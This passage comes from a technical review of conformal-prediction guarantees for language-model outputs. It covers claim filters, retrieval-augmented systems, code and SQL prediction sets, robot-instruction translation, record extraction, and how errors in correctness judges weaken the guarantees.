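| 0.10 | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 19% | 14% |

The difference was largest at the strictest level, where the ordinary filter's output helped the model little. The completed solutions contain new text, so the conformal guarantee no longer covers them.

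The graph-based filter did not preserve more final answers than the ordinary filter. At an error level of 0.1, 64% of each filter's error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. The graph-based filter also failed on biographies, where the graphs made no sense and contained loops.

### Changing the answer instead of cutting it

Emmenegger and colleagues compared their posterior sampling method, which picks among whole answers, with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. They used 682 biography prompts and 500 MATH problems. Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B generated 20 answers to each, and GPT-4o scored the claims. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts and rated how useful the outputs were. Both methods met their factuality targets.

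On MATH, the ordinary filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target reached 60%. Posterior sampling lost less content. As the target rose, the solutions it returned were more often complete.

The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4 rated each biography from 1 to 5 for completeness, fluency and helpfulness. Among returned biographies, those from posterior sampling kept higher ratings as the target rose, mainly for completeness and helpfulness. When the average included abstentions ("I don't know who or what [name] is"), posterior sampling scored lower than the filter. Its returned biographies were also slightly less likely to be free of false claims.

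Posterior sampling therefore still loses output when the target is strict. It leaves easier prompts with full answers and returns no answer for more of the hard ones, whereas the filter spreads its deletions across all prompts.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary factuality overstates progress because a filter can score well by returning empty or uninformative text. Even *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, which aims to keep more claims, acknowledges that a valid filter may keep too few to be useful. Mohri and Hashimoto, by contrast, expect better uncertainty estimates to improve their filter. The oracle supports this expectation in principle, because a better score could save any true claim that the oracle saves.

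A stronger model doesn't necessarily keep more of its answers after filtering. Without a filter, 85% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to TriviaQA were fully supported, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller Meta model from 2024. But at the 95% target, the filter left some text in only 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, compared with 60% of Llama's. The comparison is rough because each model judged its own claims, but it fits how the threshold works, since the threshold depends on the most confident errors rather than the number of errors.

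The filter keeps much more text at lower targets. At an 80% target, it kept 63% of GPT-6 Luna's claims on Natural Questions, compared with 11% at 95%. It left 79% of answers non-empty at the 80% target, and 78% of these were fully supported, up from 65% without a filter. On TriviaQA, where the unfiltered answers already exceeded the 80% target, it kept 98% of the claims and had almost no effect on factuality. The choice of target therefore explains part of the disagreement. Mohri and Hashimoto's encouraging biography result was at 80%, while the most severe losses in Rehman and Yeh's tests were at 95%.

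Mohri and Hashimoto tried allowing some false claims in each answer. They required only 70% of the remaining claims in a biography to be true, or 80% in a MATH solution, and found that this increased retention only slightly. Cherian and colleagues' adaptive levels helped more, keeping most of each answer by weakening the guarantee for difficult prompts.

How much a lost claim matters also depends on the reader. GPT-5.4 preferred heavily edited biographies to refusals. Emmenegger and colleagues did not test this preference with people, and they caution that users may not share it.

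## Guarantees for systems that retrieve documents

Several of the claim filters above were applied to answers from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. In RAG, a retriever searches a collection for passages that match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The retriever may miss the passage that contains the answer, or the model may misread it.

A user can calibrate retrieval and generation together, as if the system were one model. Each calibration example then consists of a question, the retrieved passages and the answer. Calibrating the two steps separately takes more labels, but it shows how much uncertainty each step contributes.

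### A set of passages and a set of answers

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, calibrate the steps separately and combine the results:

1. Build a passage set. A passage's nonconformity score is the negative of its similarity to the question. The threshold comes from calibration questions with a known most relevant passage.
2. Build an answer set for each passage in the passage set. The model writes 30 answers from the passage, and an answer's confidence is the share of the 30 with the same meaning. The threshold comes from calibration questions where the model received the most relevant passage.
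3. Merge the answer sets and remove duplicates.

Suppose the user tolerates 10% failures overall and allots 5% to each step. The final set can miss the right answer only if the passage set lacks the relevant passage or the answer set for that passage lacks a right answer. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(no right answer in the final set) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

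Coverage is therefore at least 90%. The bound holds however the two failures are related, so the same calibration questions can serve both steps.

Actual coverage is often higher than guaranteed. If the failures were independent, the relevant passage alone would give coverage of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If both steps always failed on the same questions, it would give 95%. The model may also find the right answer in another passage or remember it from training, and these cases aren't included in the proof. In the experiments, coverage was close to the target for each step and usually above the target for the final set.

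An even split of the budget isn't always best. If the retriever nearly always ranks the relevant passage first, giving retrieval only 2% adds few passages, and the remaining 8% allows smaller answer sets. With a poor retriever, the same split could add many passages, each with its own answers. Li and colleagues tune the split with Bayesian optimisation, which tries several splits, models how set size depends on them, and uses the model to choose the next one to try. Any split that adds up to 10% is valid, because the final thresholds come from questions that weren't used to tune it.

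### Tests on questions the system could answer

Li and colleagues tested the method on four collections of questions, with 300 questions for calibration, 300 for tuning and 400 for testing in each. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023. The table shows the average number of distinct meanings in the final set for some of the tests:

| Model | Questions | 80% target, untuned | 80% target, tuned | 90% target, untuned | 90% target, tuned |
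|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Biomedical (BioASQ) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 6.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 3.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 10.7 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 19.1 | 15.1 | 122.6 | 117.9 |

They report that tuning reduced set size by 16% on average at these two targets, counting both the marginal and two-level versions of the method. The benefit is less certain for the marginal version shown here. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions at the 90% target, tuning reduced set size by 1.9 meanings, but the tuned set size had a standard deviation of 2.7 across five random seeds.

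The sets are also hard to use. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, an ordinary RAG system missed James Mason. TRAQ included him in a set of five names, along with Garland and Lady Gaga, who starred in a later version. The test for correctness was lenient, since an answer passed if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. "James Dean" would score 0.5 against "James Mason" and pass.

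The most important limitation is that Li and colleagues kept only questions that met the proof's two assumptions: the retriever's top 20 passages include the most relevant one, and the model's 30 answers from that passage include a right one. On the biomedical questions, the retriever placed a relevant passage in the top 20 only 76% of the time, so without this selection the proof would support coverage of at most about 68% (0.76 × 0.9).

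One proposed partial remedy uses a classifier to predict whether the model can answer and a conformal threshold to determine when to add "I do not know" to the set. The classifier was 95% accurate, but its input included the most relevant passage, which a deployed system would still have to find.

### Bounding the risk of a configuration

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) calculates how badly an existing system might perform, without changing the system. A configuration specifies the number of retrieved examples, the number of generated answers and how different those answers must be from each other. The risk of an output is a number from 0 to 1, here one minus the word overlap (ROUGE-L) between the reference and the best generated answer.

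The method runs one configuration on the calibration prompts, averages the risk, and adds a margin for sampling error. If the average risk on 1,000 prompts is 0.80, the true average is at most about 0.82 with 90% confidence. With 100 prompts, the limit rises to about 0.87. Kang and colleagues write the guarantee as if it applied to a single test prompt, but the calculation bounds only the average risk. The method can also start from a tolerated risk and return the configurations that pass a learn-then-test procedure.

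This bound needs no assumption about the quality of the retriever, because a bad retriever simply raises the measured risk. Assumptions about the retriever enter in a separate theorem, which states that retrieval probably lowers the bound. The theorem requires that:

- the retriever on average rates examples with the same answer as more similar to the prompt than examples with a different answer;
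- this difference does not vary too much;
- the collection holds enough examples of every answer.

The theorem also treats the language model as a single attention layer and each example as a single token, so it explains why retrieval might help but doesn't guarantee that it helps a real model. Even with a very large collection, the theorem allows a probability of 25/(16N) for poor retrieval, where N is the number of retrieved examples. That is 10% for 15 examples, 31% for five, and over 100% for one, so the theorem gives no guarantee when only one example is retrieved.

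The experiments fit this pattern. The table gives the upper limits on average risk, at 90% confidence, for writing subject lines for emails:

| Model | No retrieved examples | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.897 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.772 |

A single example slightly raised the limit for Llama-2-7B, and five examples lowered it for every model. These figures are not error rates, because a good subject line can share few words with the reference. The retrieved texts were also solved examples for the model to imitate rather than sources of facts, so the results are weak evidence of how often a RAG system makes false claims.

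### Filtering claims with the retrieved text

A claim filter can use the retrieved passages as evidence. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, score a claim c in the answer to question x by

max over passages d of similarity(x, d) × similarity(c, d),

with negative values set to zero. If a passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim, the claim scores at least 0.72. Calibration then works as in Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, with separate thresholds for groups of questions where needed. Rehman and Yeh later used the same score.

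Feng and colleagues tested the method, Conformal-RAG, with OpenAI's GPT-4o on biographies, general-knowledge questions and medical questions. With an 85% target on biographies, it deleted 9% of claims, while a filter based on the model's own confidence deleted 87%. The score may not account for all of this difference, because Feng and colleagues note that a model working from documents makes fewer false claims, which leaves the filter less to delete.

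The same score performed much worse for Rehman and Yeh, who kept only 30% to 69% of claims at the same 85% target across their six combinations of model and benchmark. They used smaller models, harder questions and only 30 calibration examples, any of which could explain the difference.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to usefulness. One medical question was how soon someone can take Tylenol after a cocktail. The filter deleted the claim that no exact waiting time is specified, which scored 0.231, and kept the claim that a small amount of alcohol with the drug is usually safe, which scored 0.472. Feng and colleagues describe the deleted claim as true but irrelevant, though it arguably comes closer to answering "how soon" than the claim the filter kept.

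In newer systems, a language model acts as an agent that reads the first passages and decides whether to search again. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent searches, as long as each question and everything the agent did for it form one calibration example. The agent's decision to stop has no separate guarantee. The agent's searches do affect the claim scores, however. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* credits a passage found by a follow-up search for matching that search, not the user's question. If the agent searches for the wrong person, claims about that person could therefore score highly.

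### Selecting the passages

Other methods apply conformal prediction only to the passages. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) filters retrieved snippets to keep a chosen share of the relevant ones. The filter met its targets and made the text given to the model two to three times shorter. Factual accuracy improved under strict filtering and stayed stable at moderate settings, which suggests that most of the deleted text was redundant or irrelevant.

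Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, select passages that probably come from the correct source. Selecting passages this way improved answer quality by up to 6% on some datasets. But they warn that the conformal guarantee doesn't hold in general, because whether the examples are exchangeable depends on how the retriever is set up.

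A valid guarantee for passages does not cover what the model writes from them. It also weakens when an answer needs several passages. If a question requires two, and each has a 90% chance of being kept, the chance that both are kept could be as low as 80%.

### Supported by the text or true

A passage can be wrong, and a true claim can be missing from every passage. Suppose the retriever returns a bookseller's page that correctly names the author of *Frankenstein* but gives 1831, the date of a revised edition, as the year it first appeared:

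| Claim | Supported by the page | True |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | Yes | Yes |
| It first appeared in 1831 | Yes | No |
| Shelley was born in London | No | Yes |
| Lord Byron wrote the preface | No | No |

A filter that removed exactly the claims the retrieved documents don't support would keep the wrong date and delete the correct birthplace. A filter that removed exactly the false claims would do the opposite. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that existing methods often conflate support with truth.

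Whether a guarantee covers truth or only support from the retrieved passages depends on the verdicts used in calibration. TRAQ compares answers with reference answers, so an error taken from a wrong passage counts against the system. In the tests of Conformal-RAG and those by Rehman and Yeh, a language model judged each claim using both the reference answer and the retrieved passages. If the reference answer is only "Mary Shelley", it doesn't show when her book was published, so the model would probably judge a claim about the date from the passages. "Fully supported" is therefore a safer description of those results than "true".

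*CiteGuard* covers only whether claims are supported, and limits the average share of accepted claims that are not. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, it cut this share from about 30% to below 10% and kept 86% to 92% of the supported claims. It kept a much larger share than in Rehman and Yeh's tests, but its guarantee is weaker. If ten answers have ten claims each, a 10% limit allows one unsupported claim in every answer, whereas a claim filter with a 90% target would allow unsupported claims in only one of the ten answers.

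Guaranteeing that the retrieved documents support an answer may be the right goal for a system that answers questions about a company's own rules, where the documents are authoritative. For news or medicine, this guarantee protects the reader only as far as the collection is accurate and up to date.

### When the documents change

If a company adds thousands of documents after calibrating its system, the retrieved passages and answers change even if the questions stay the same. The old calibration examples then no longer represent the system in use. How this affects the guarantee depends on the method.

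Adding documents to TRAQ's collection doesn't change the similarity between a question and its relevant passage, so that passage still meets the threshold as often as before. But new passages can push it out of the top 20, which breaks the assumption about the retriever. Even without that limit, more passages would meet the threshold, so the final sets would grow. Deleting or rewriting the relevant passage removes the basis for the guarantee.

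In Conformal-RAG, a claim's score is a maximum over the retrieved passages. If the retriever adds passages and the answer stays the same, the score can rise but never fall, so a false claim that was below the threshold may now pass.

In C-RAG, the user has to measure the risk again when the document collection changes. Kang and colleagues prove a bound for distribution shift, which requires a limit on the distance between the calibration and test distributions of prompts and references. In their tests, the bound rose roughly linearly with this distance. However, they created the shift by reweighting test prompts and did not change the documents. If only the documents change, the distance is zero, but the risk may be quite different.

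After an update, the safest option is to run the calibration questions through the system again and judge the new outputs. The user can keep the old questions after checking that their reference answers are still right.

Some studies don't test the retriever. Chen and colleagues assumed that it always finds enough material. Given each person's Wikipedia page, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, did about as well on biographies of obscure people as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This design isolates the effect of the claim filter, but it doesn't test what happens when the retriever finds a page about someone else with the same name, an outdated page or only part of the evidence. Rehman and Yeh used a real retriever, but they used only HotpotQA questions with at least two known source documents and a match in their Wikipedia collection. Deployed systems would also receive questions that the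 collection can't answer, and these remain largely untested.

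## Guarantees for code and other structured output

Code differs from prose in two ways that matter for calibration. It follows a strict grammar, so software can split a program into parts and leave some of them blank. A computer can also run it, which makes it easy to label as right or wrong.

### Programs with holes

A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which each node stands for a unit such as a statement, a function call or an argument. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) replace doubtful parts of this tree with holes. The resulting partial program represents every complete program that can be made by filling the holes. Each hole must replace a whole subtree, meaning a node and everything below it. This rules out fragments such as `print([??)`, where the brackets don't match.

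Suppose the task is to add up prices in dollars and round the total to the nearest cent, and the model writes:

```
def total(prices):
    return round(sum(prices), 1)
```

The last argument should be 2, because 1 rounds to the nearest ten cents. Each leaf's score is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model gives `round` a probability of 95%, `sum` 98%, `prices` 99% and `1` only 50%, their scores are 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.69. This example assumes that the rest of the tree scores 0.

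The method removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total cost of the remaining code at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, removing the `1` is enough:

```
def total(prices):
    return round(sum(prices), ??)
```

The set now includes the right program and wrong ones that end in 0 or 7. With a threshold of 0.07 and only one hole allowed, the method would have to remove the whole call and leave `return ??`, which gives the user almost no information.

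An integer program, an optimisation over yes-or-no choices, selects the code to remove at all candidate thresholds together. It limits the number of holes and ensures that code deleted at one threshold stays deleted at stricter ones, so a stricter threshold cannot increase misses.

Calibration compares each partial program with a reference program. It picks the highest threshold that passes the binomial test from conformal language modeling, which gives the same two-level guarantee. With 200 calibration prompts, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the test allows at most 26 misses.

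### How much code survives

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. PICARD, a system built on Google's T5 model, turned questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, completed short Python programs. Coverage met the target in every test.

At a 15% error level, the method removed about 45% of the nodes in the SQL trees and 55% in the Python trees. A greedy method that removed the least likely node at each step deleted about 55% in the SQL trees and 65% in the Python trees. Allowing more holes made little difference, which suggests that most errors were in one part of the program.

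The method deleted a lot of code for a modest gain in coverage. PICARD's first answer already matched the reference about 70% of the time, and raising coverage to 85% meant deleting nearly half of the average query. Because one threshold applies to all queries, the method also replaces correct code with a hole if the model was unsure of it. Returning several of the model's top predictions as complete programs instead raised coverage only slightly.

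In one example, PICARD had to write a query counting car models from the USA but left out the table that lists the models. The partial query kept the count and the country and replaced the join between tables with `JOIN ?? on ??`. This shows a programmer where to look, but Khakhar and colleagues did not test whether people find partial queries useful.

### Matching a reference or passing tests

A program can be correct without resembling the reference program. If the reference for the price function adds the prices in a loop, the partial program that uses `sum` counts as a miss, even though filling its hole with 2 would make it work.

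Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, promise that the prediction set contains a program that passes the tests. Their method, RisCoSet, samples 20 extra programs for each calibration task, runs them, and adds those that pass to the list of correct answers. It calibrates with learn-then-test, so the sets don't have to be nested.

The experiments used three open models from 2024, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, and collections of short, stand-alone Python problems. At a 15% error level, RisCoSet reduced the number of deleted nodes by 24.5% on MBPP and 20.3% on APPS, compared with the better of the two earlier methods. Part of this reduction comes from accepting more programs as correct, so the methods' guarantees differ slightly.

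Running every sampled program can be expensive. RisCoSet can instead accept the programs the model is most confident in without testing them, as long as a limited share of all the sampled programs are wrongly accepted. The promised coverage falls from 1−α to (1−α) × (1 − that share). With α = 0.1 on MBPP, Xu and colleagues obtained these results:

| Wrongly accepted programs allowed | Coverage promised | Coverage observed | Nodes deleted | Test runs avoided |
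|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 72% | 12% |
| 10% | 81% | 83% | 51% | 29% |
| 20% | 72% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| 30% | 63% | 67% | 3% | 84% |

In the last row, the method keeps nearly all the code only because the guarantee is so weak. At the strictest setting, it removes almost three-quarters of the average program.

A wrong program can also pass its tests. If the only test for the price function adds $1.20 and $2.30, the version that rounds to one decimal place passes, because both versions return 3.5. The same problem affects SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues that runs developers' tests on each proposed patch. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that *UTBoost* (2025) used generated tests to find 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly marked as passing.

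A formal specification is stricter than a set of tests because it defines the required behaviour for every input. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), the benchmark's hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that formal verification caught. A guarantee calibrated on those tests would count programs with the missed defects as correct. But specifications can be incomplete too, and coding agents gained nothing from writing their own because they left out some of the required behaviour.

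### Database queries

A wrong SQL query can return the right table by luck. Queries for "customers over 60" and "customers aged 60 or over" give the same result if no customer in the database is exactly 60. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for a system that abstains when unsure.

The system samples 50 queries per question, groups those that return the same result, and answers with a query from the largest group if its share reaches a threshold. As in conformal abstention, calibration limits the probability of giving a wrong answer, here to 10%. Standard practice is to mark a query right if it agrees with the reference query on the one database supplied with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues also ran the queries on a suite of several dozen databases for each subject, and asked two SQL experts to judge the answers of two models.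 The table shows how often the system gave a wrong answer, as a share of all questions, when calibrated in the standard way:

| Model | Judged on one database | Judged on the suite | Judged by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

The first two columns average three runs, and the experts judged one of them.

Using the suite for both grouping and calibration brought the error rate, measured with the suite, back to about 10% for all four models. The systems then answered between 74% and 92% of questions, which for three of the models was 14 to 17 percentage points lower than before.

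The suite is not a reliable standard either. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, but also 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Some of the disagreement comes from the benchmark, since an estimated 17.5% of its questions have a defective reference query.

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) applies conformal prediction earlier in the process, to classifiers that flag points where the model's output may diverge from the correct output. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability may not hold in this setting.

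### Instructions for robots

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for requirements such as "always stay below this speed" or "eventually reach the dock". A robot's planner can execute a formula in such a language, but it needs a single formula rather than a set of candidates. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore either accepts a model's translation of an instruction or abstains.

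The system scores a formula by averaging two signals. For the first, one model translates the formula back into English, and another judges how well the result matches the instruction. For the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the resulting formulas are equivalent. Calibration then uses the same rule as conformal abstention to limit the probability that the system accepts a wrong formula.

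OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made errors in about 48% of its translations of instructions into Signal Temporal Logic. The system accepted 35% of the resulting formulas under a limit that allowed at most 10% of all formulas to be both wrong and accepted. Under the same limit, it could have accepted about 21% by choosing at random (0.10/0.48), or 62% with a score that perfectly separated correct formulas from wrong ones. If the system used its full 10% allowance, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong, which is a high rate for instructions that a robot will carry out.

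A fine-tuned Llama model did better on SpaTiaL, a language for spatial tasks. Its error rate on the hardest instructions was 31%. The system abstained on about 23% of all these instructions and accepted a wrong formula for 8.8% of them.

Agreement between translations was too coarse to use alone. When all five translations of a Signal Temporal Logic instruction agreed, 37.5% were still wrong. Because these cases all had the same score, the system had to accept all of them or none, so it could not meet any limit below 27%.

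Before the system translates an instruction, a filter checks whether it resembles those in a reference set. The filter turns the instruction into an embedding, measures the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the set, and ranks this distance among those of calibration instructions. If the distance is among the largest, the filter declines the instruction. It declines at most 5% of instructions that are exchangeable with the calibration data.

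Wang, Luo and colleagues tested the filter by calibrating on one level of difficulty and using the threshold on another. The rate of accepted errors exceeded the 10% limit in four of six combinations without the filter, but in only one with it. In that one, the rate stayed at 15.1% because the filter flagged only 2.6% of the instructions as unusual. Before filtering, the rate also exceeded 10% in two of the three tests where the difficulty didn't change, at 12.5% and 13.7%, so the change in difficulty didn't cause all of the excess.

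### Extracting records

Many systems use language models to turn text into records, such as a list of drugs or a form with named fields. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) calculates how often such a system must abstain if its average error μ exceeds the error α allowed among the outputs it returns:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose 40% of outputs are wrong and the limit on errors among returned outputs is 10%. Even with a perfect score, which would let the system withhold only wrong outputs, it would have to withhold a third of all outputs. Out of 300 outputs, 120 would be wrong, and withholding 100 of those would leave 200, of which 20 (10%) would be wrong.

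The table shows this minimum for five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The error is one minus F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented items:

| Task | Average error | Minimum abstention at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Records in JSON, a standard data format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Names in news (CoNLL-2003) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Rare and emerging names (WNUT-17) | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| Names in fine-grained categories (Few-NERD) | 54.0% | 48.9% |

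The JSON task met the limit without any abstentions. A record with one wrong field gets partial credit, so this doesn't mean that 97% of the records were flawless. For names, almost no combination of model and score could be certified at a 10% limit, and only 16% of combinations could be certified at a 30% limit.

An overall error rate can hide higher error rates in parts of a record. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract terms from 1,000 US drug labels. A language model judged 97.7% of the terms correct, so a single threshold with a 5% error limit accepted all of them. With separate thresholds, the system still accepted every adverse reaction but rejected 60% of the terms about drug interactions and all those about use in children.

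On radiology reports, with a 10% limit on errors among accepted terms, the system rejected 59% of the terms from GPT-4.1 and 20% of those from Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. The accepted terms were correct 87.6% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama-4-Maverick, short of the 90% target. Shrestha and Kim say their method has a finite-sample guarantee, but the threshold rule only requires an error rate of at most 10% in the calibration data. It adds no margin for chance, which may explain the shortfall.

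### Coding agents

Coding agents now work for hours and change many files. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a conformal guarantee on the correctness of such changes. The nearest test is by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, who had an agent make several attempts at web tasks such as booking a hotel. They calibrated how many attempts to return so that at least one was successful, and used a language model to judge success. They also describe a method that finds a stretch of a failed agent's actions likely to contain its first mistake, so that a user can return the agent to that point.

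Long tasks would be hard to certify. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code. The best model solved 18.5%. By Kotte's formula, a system with that success rate would have to decline at least 79% of such projects to keep errors within 10%, even with a perfect confidence score.

Partial programs may also fit these tasks poorly. A hole can replace code that the model wrote, but a faulty patch may lack a change to a file that the agent never opened. Khakhar and colleagues describe a check that tests only whether the reference contains all the remaining code. Taken literally, this check could pass an incomplete patch that has no hole where the missing code belongs.

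## What happens when the correctness judge is wrong

Every correctness judge makes mistakes. Tests, for example, can pass a faulty program. A conformal guarantee with a 90% target limits how often the judge would reject the output, not how often the output is wrong. Quach and colleagues prove a bound on the judge's average verdict on future outputs, so their guarantee is meaningful only if a favourable verdict reflects a good output, which they list among their assumptions.

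### From verdicts to truth

Suppose the judge accepts a sampled set whenever it accepts at least one answer in it. Then

P(set contains a right answer) = P(judge accepts) − P(judge accepts wrongly) + P(judge rejects wrongly).

If the judge accepts 90% of sets, and 8% of all sets are wrongly accepted, true coverage is 82%, provided the judge never rejects a good set. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of all sets, true coverage is 87%. The theorem does not bound either error rate.

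A judge's small error rate adds up across the claims in an answer. Suppose a filtered answer has ten claims, and each has a 1% chance of being false even though the judge approved it. If these errors are independent, 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of approved answers contain an undetected error. With a 90% target, only about 81% of outputs would then be free of false claims. Fewer answers are affected if the errors cluster. If every affected answer were wrong in all ten claims, only 1% of approved answers would contain an error.

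The guarantee still holds if the judge's only mistake is to reject some correct answers. Quach and colleagues prove this for sampled sets, because a judge that never accepts a wrong answer counts every true miss as a miss. However, a judge that is too strict leads to larger sets or leaves no valid setting.

### The judges in use

| Judge | Used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | Trivia questions | Rejects right answers in other words |
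| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) of at least 0.35 | News summaries | Can accept a summary with a changed fact |
| Word overlap of at least 0.4 | Single sentences in summaries and X-ray reports | Can miss a "no" |
| CheXbert, a model that labels X-ray reports | Whole X-ray reports | Checks only 14 labels |
| People | Claims in GPT-4 answers | Expensive, and people disagree |
| A language model with reference material | Claims in biographies, medical answers and retrieval systems | May repeat the generator's mistakes |

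The first four come from Quach and colleagues, who chose the overlap thresholds by looking at examples. "There is no fluid in the lungs" and "There is fluid in the lungs" have an overlap of 0.92, so either sentence would pass as a match for the other.

CheXbert labels both the generated report and the radiologist's, and the generated report fails if any of the 14 labels differs. But the labels don't record which lung a finding is in, so a report can name the wrong lung and still pass. CheXbert can also mislabel the same phrase in both reports.

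Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo both to write the medical answers and to label the claims in them. In K-QA, one of their four question sets, physicians wrote only 201 of the 1,077 reference answers, and a language model wrote the rest. The answer, the reference or the label could therefore be wrong, and similar models produced all three.

The judge in Rehman and Yeh's tests was stricter. It labeled each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims counted as factual. A true but irrelevant claim therefore counted as an error, which may have made the filter delete more claims than factuality alone required.

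### How often judges and people disagree

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared automatic claim labels with those of two human annotators. The annotators saw each claim in context with up to ten web search results, but not the automatic label. One agreed with the automatic labels on 80% of claims and the other on 75%. For biographies checked against Wikipedia passages, agreement was 79% and 68%. These figures don't show whether the annotators or the automatic labels were right, and the gap between annotators suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the annotators.

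Another 2026 comparison, *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, was more favourable. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims in a sample of 101. Gemini-3 Flash had caught all of them and GPT-5.2 all but one, and each had wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 supported claims. But the sample was small. Gemini-3 Flash had approved about 50 claims, and finding no errors among them is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. At that rate, almost half of ten-claim answers would contain an undetected error.

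Careful human labels are more consistent but expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) puts the cost at about $7.50 per claim, so labelling 500 answers with ten claims each would cost $37,500. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, all three labels matched on 94% of them. The extra annotators already had the passage behind the original verdict, which made their task easier than checking a claim from scratch.

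A judge's error rate also depends on which model it judges. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic metrics misestimate factual accuracy by different amounts for different systems, so a correction estimated from one model's answers may be wrong for another's.

### Random errors

Random mistakes often make calibration stricter. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested this in *SCOPE* (unrelated to SCOPE-Gen) on a system in which a language model picks the better of two responses. The system accepts the model's choice only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. The goal is an error rate of at most 10% among accepted choices, with human preferences as the right answers.

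They flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. If the true error rate among accepted choices is e, and a share f of the labels is flipped, the error rate that calibration sees is

e(1−f) + (1−e)f = e + f(1−2e).

With 5% of labels flipped, the apparent rate stays within 10% only if the true rate is at most 5.6%. With 10% flipped, the true rate has to be zero. The experiment closely followed this calculation. The last two columns give the range over four models and three benchmarks:

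| Labels flipped | Highest true error rate that meets the limit | Observed error rate | Choices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.8–10.0% | 25–98% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.6–5.6% | 6–82% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.3–2.2% | 1–20% |
| 15% | None | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| 20% | None | 0–0.4% | 0–0.4% |

Badshah and colleagues consider this the desirable way to fail, because the system abstains instead of exceeding its limit. But the system stops being useful once the share of flipped labels approaches the error level, and the audit above found disagreement on at least 20% of claims.

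Something similar happens in classification with a fixed list of labels. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from one annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew. A randomly chosen wrong label usually has a high nonconformity score, which pushes the threshold up. If 5% of labels are wrong and all of them fall outside the sets, covering 90% of all labels requires covering 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, of the correct ones.

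Noise with a pattern can instead lower coverage. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples of rare classes as the most common class, and coverage fell below 90%. They regard such failures as exceptional, but they also prove that for any label noise, some score gives lower coverage than it would with clean labels.

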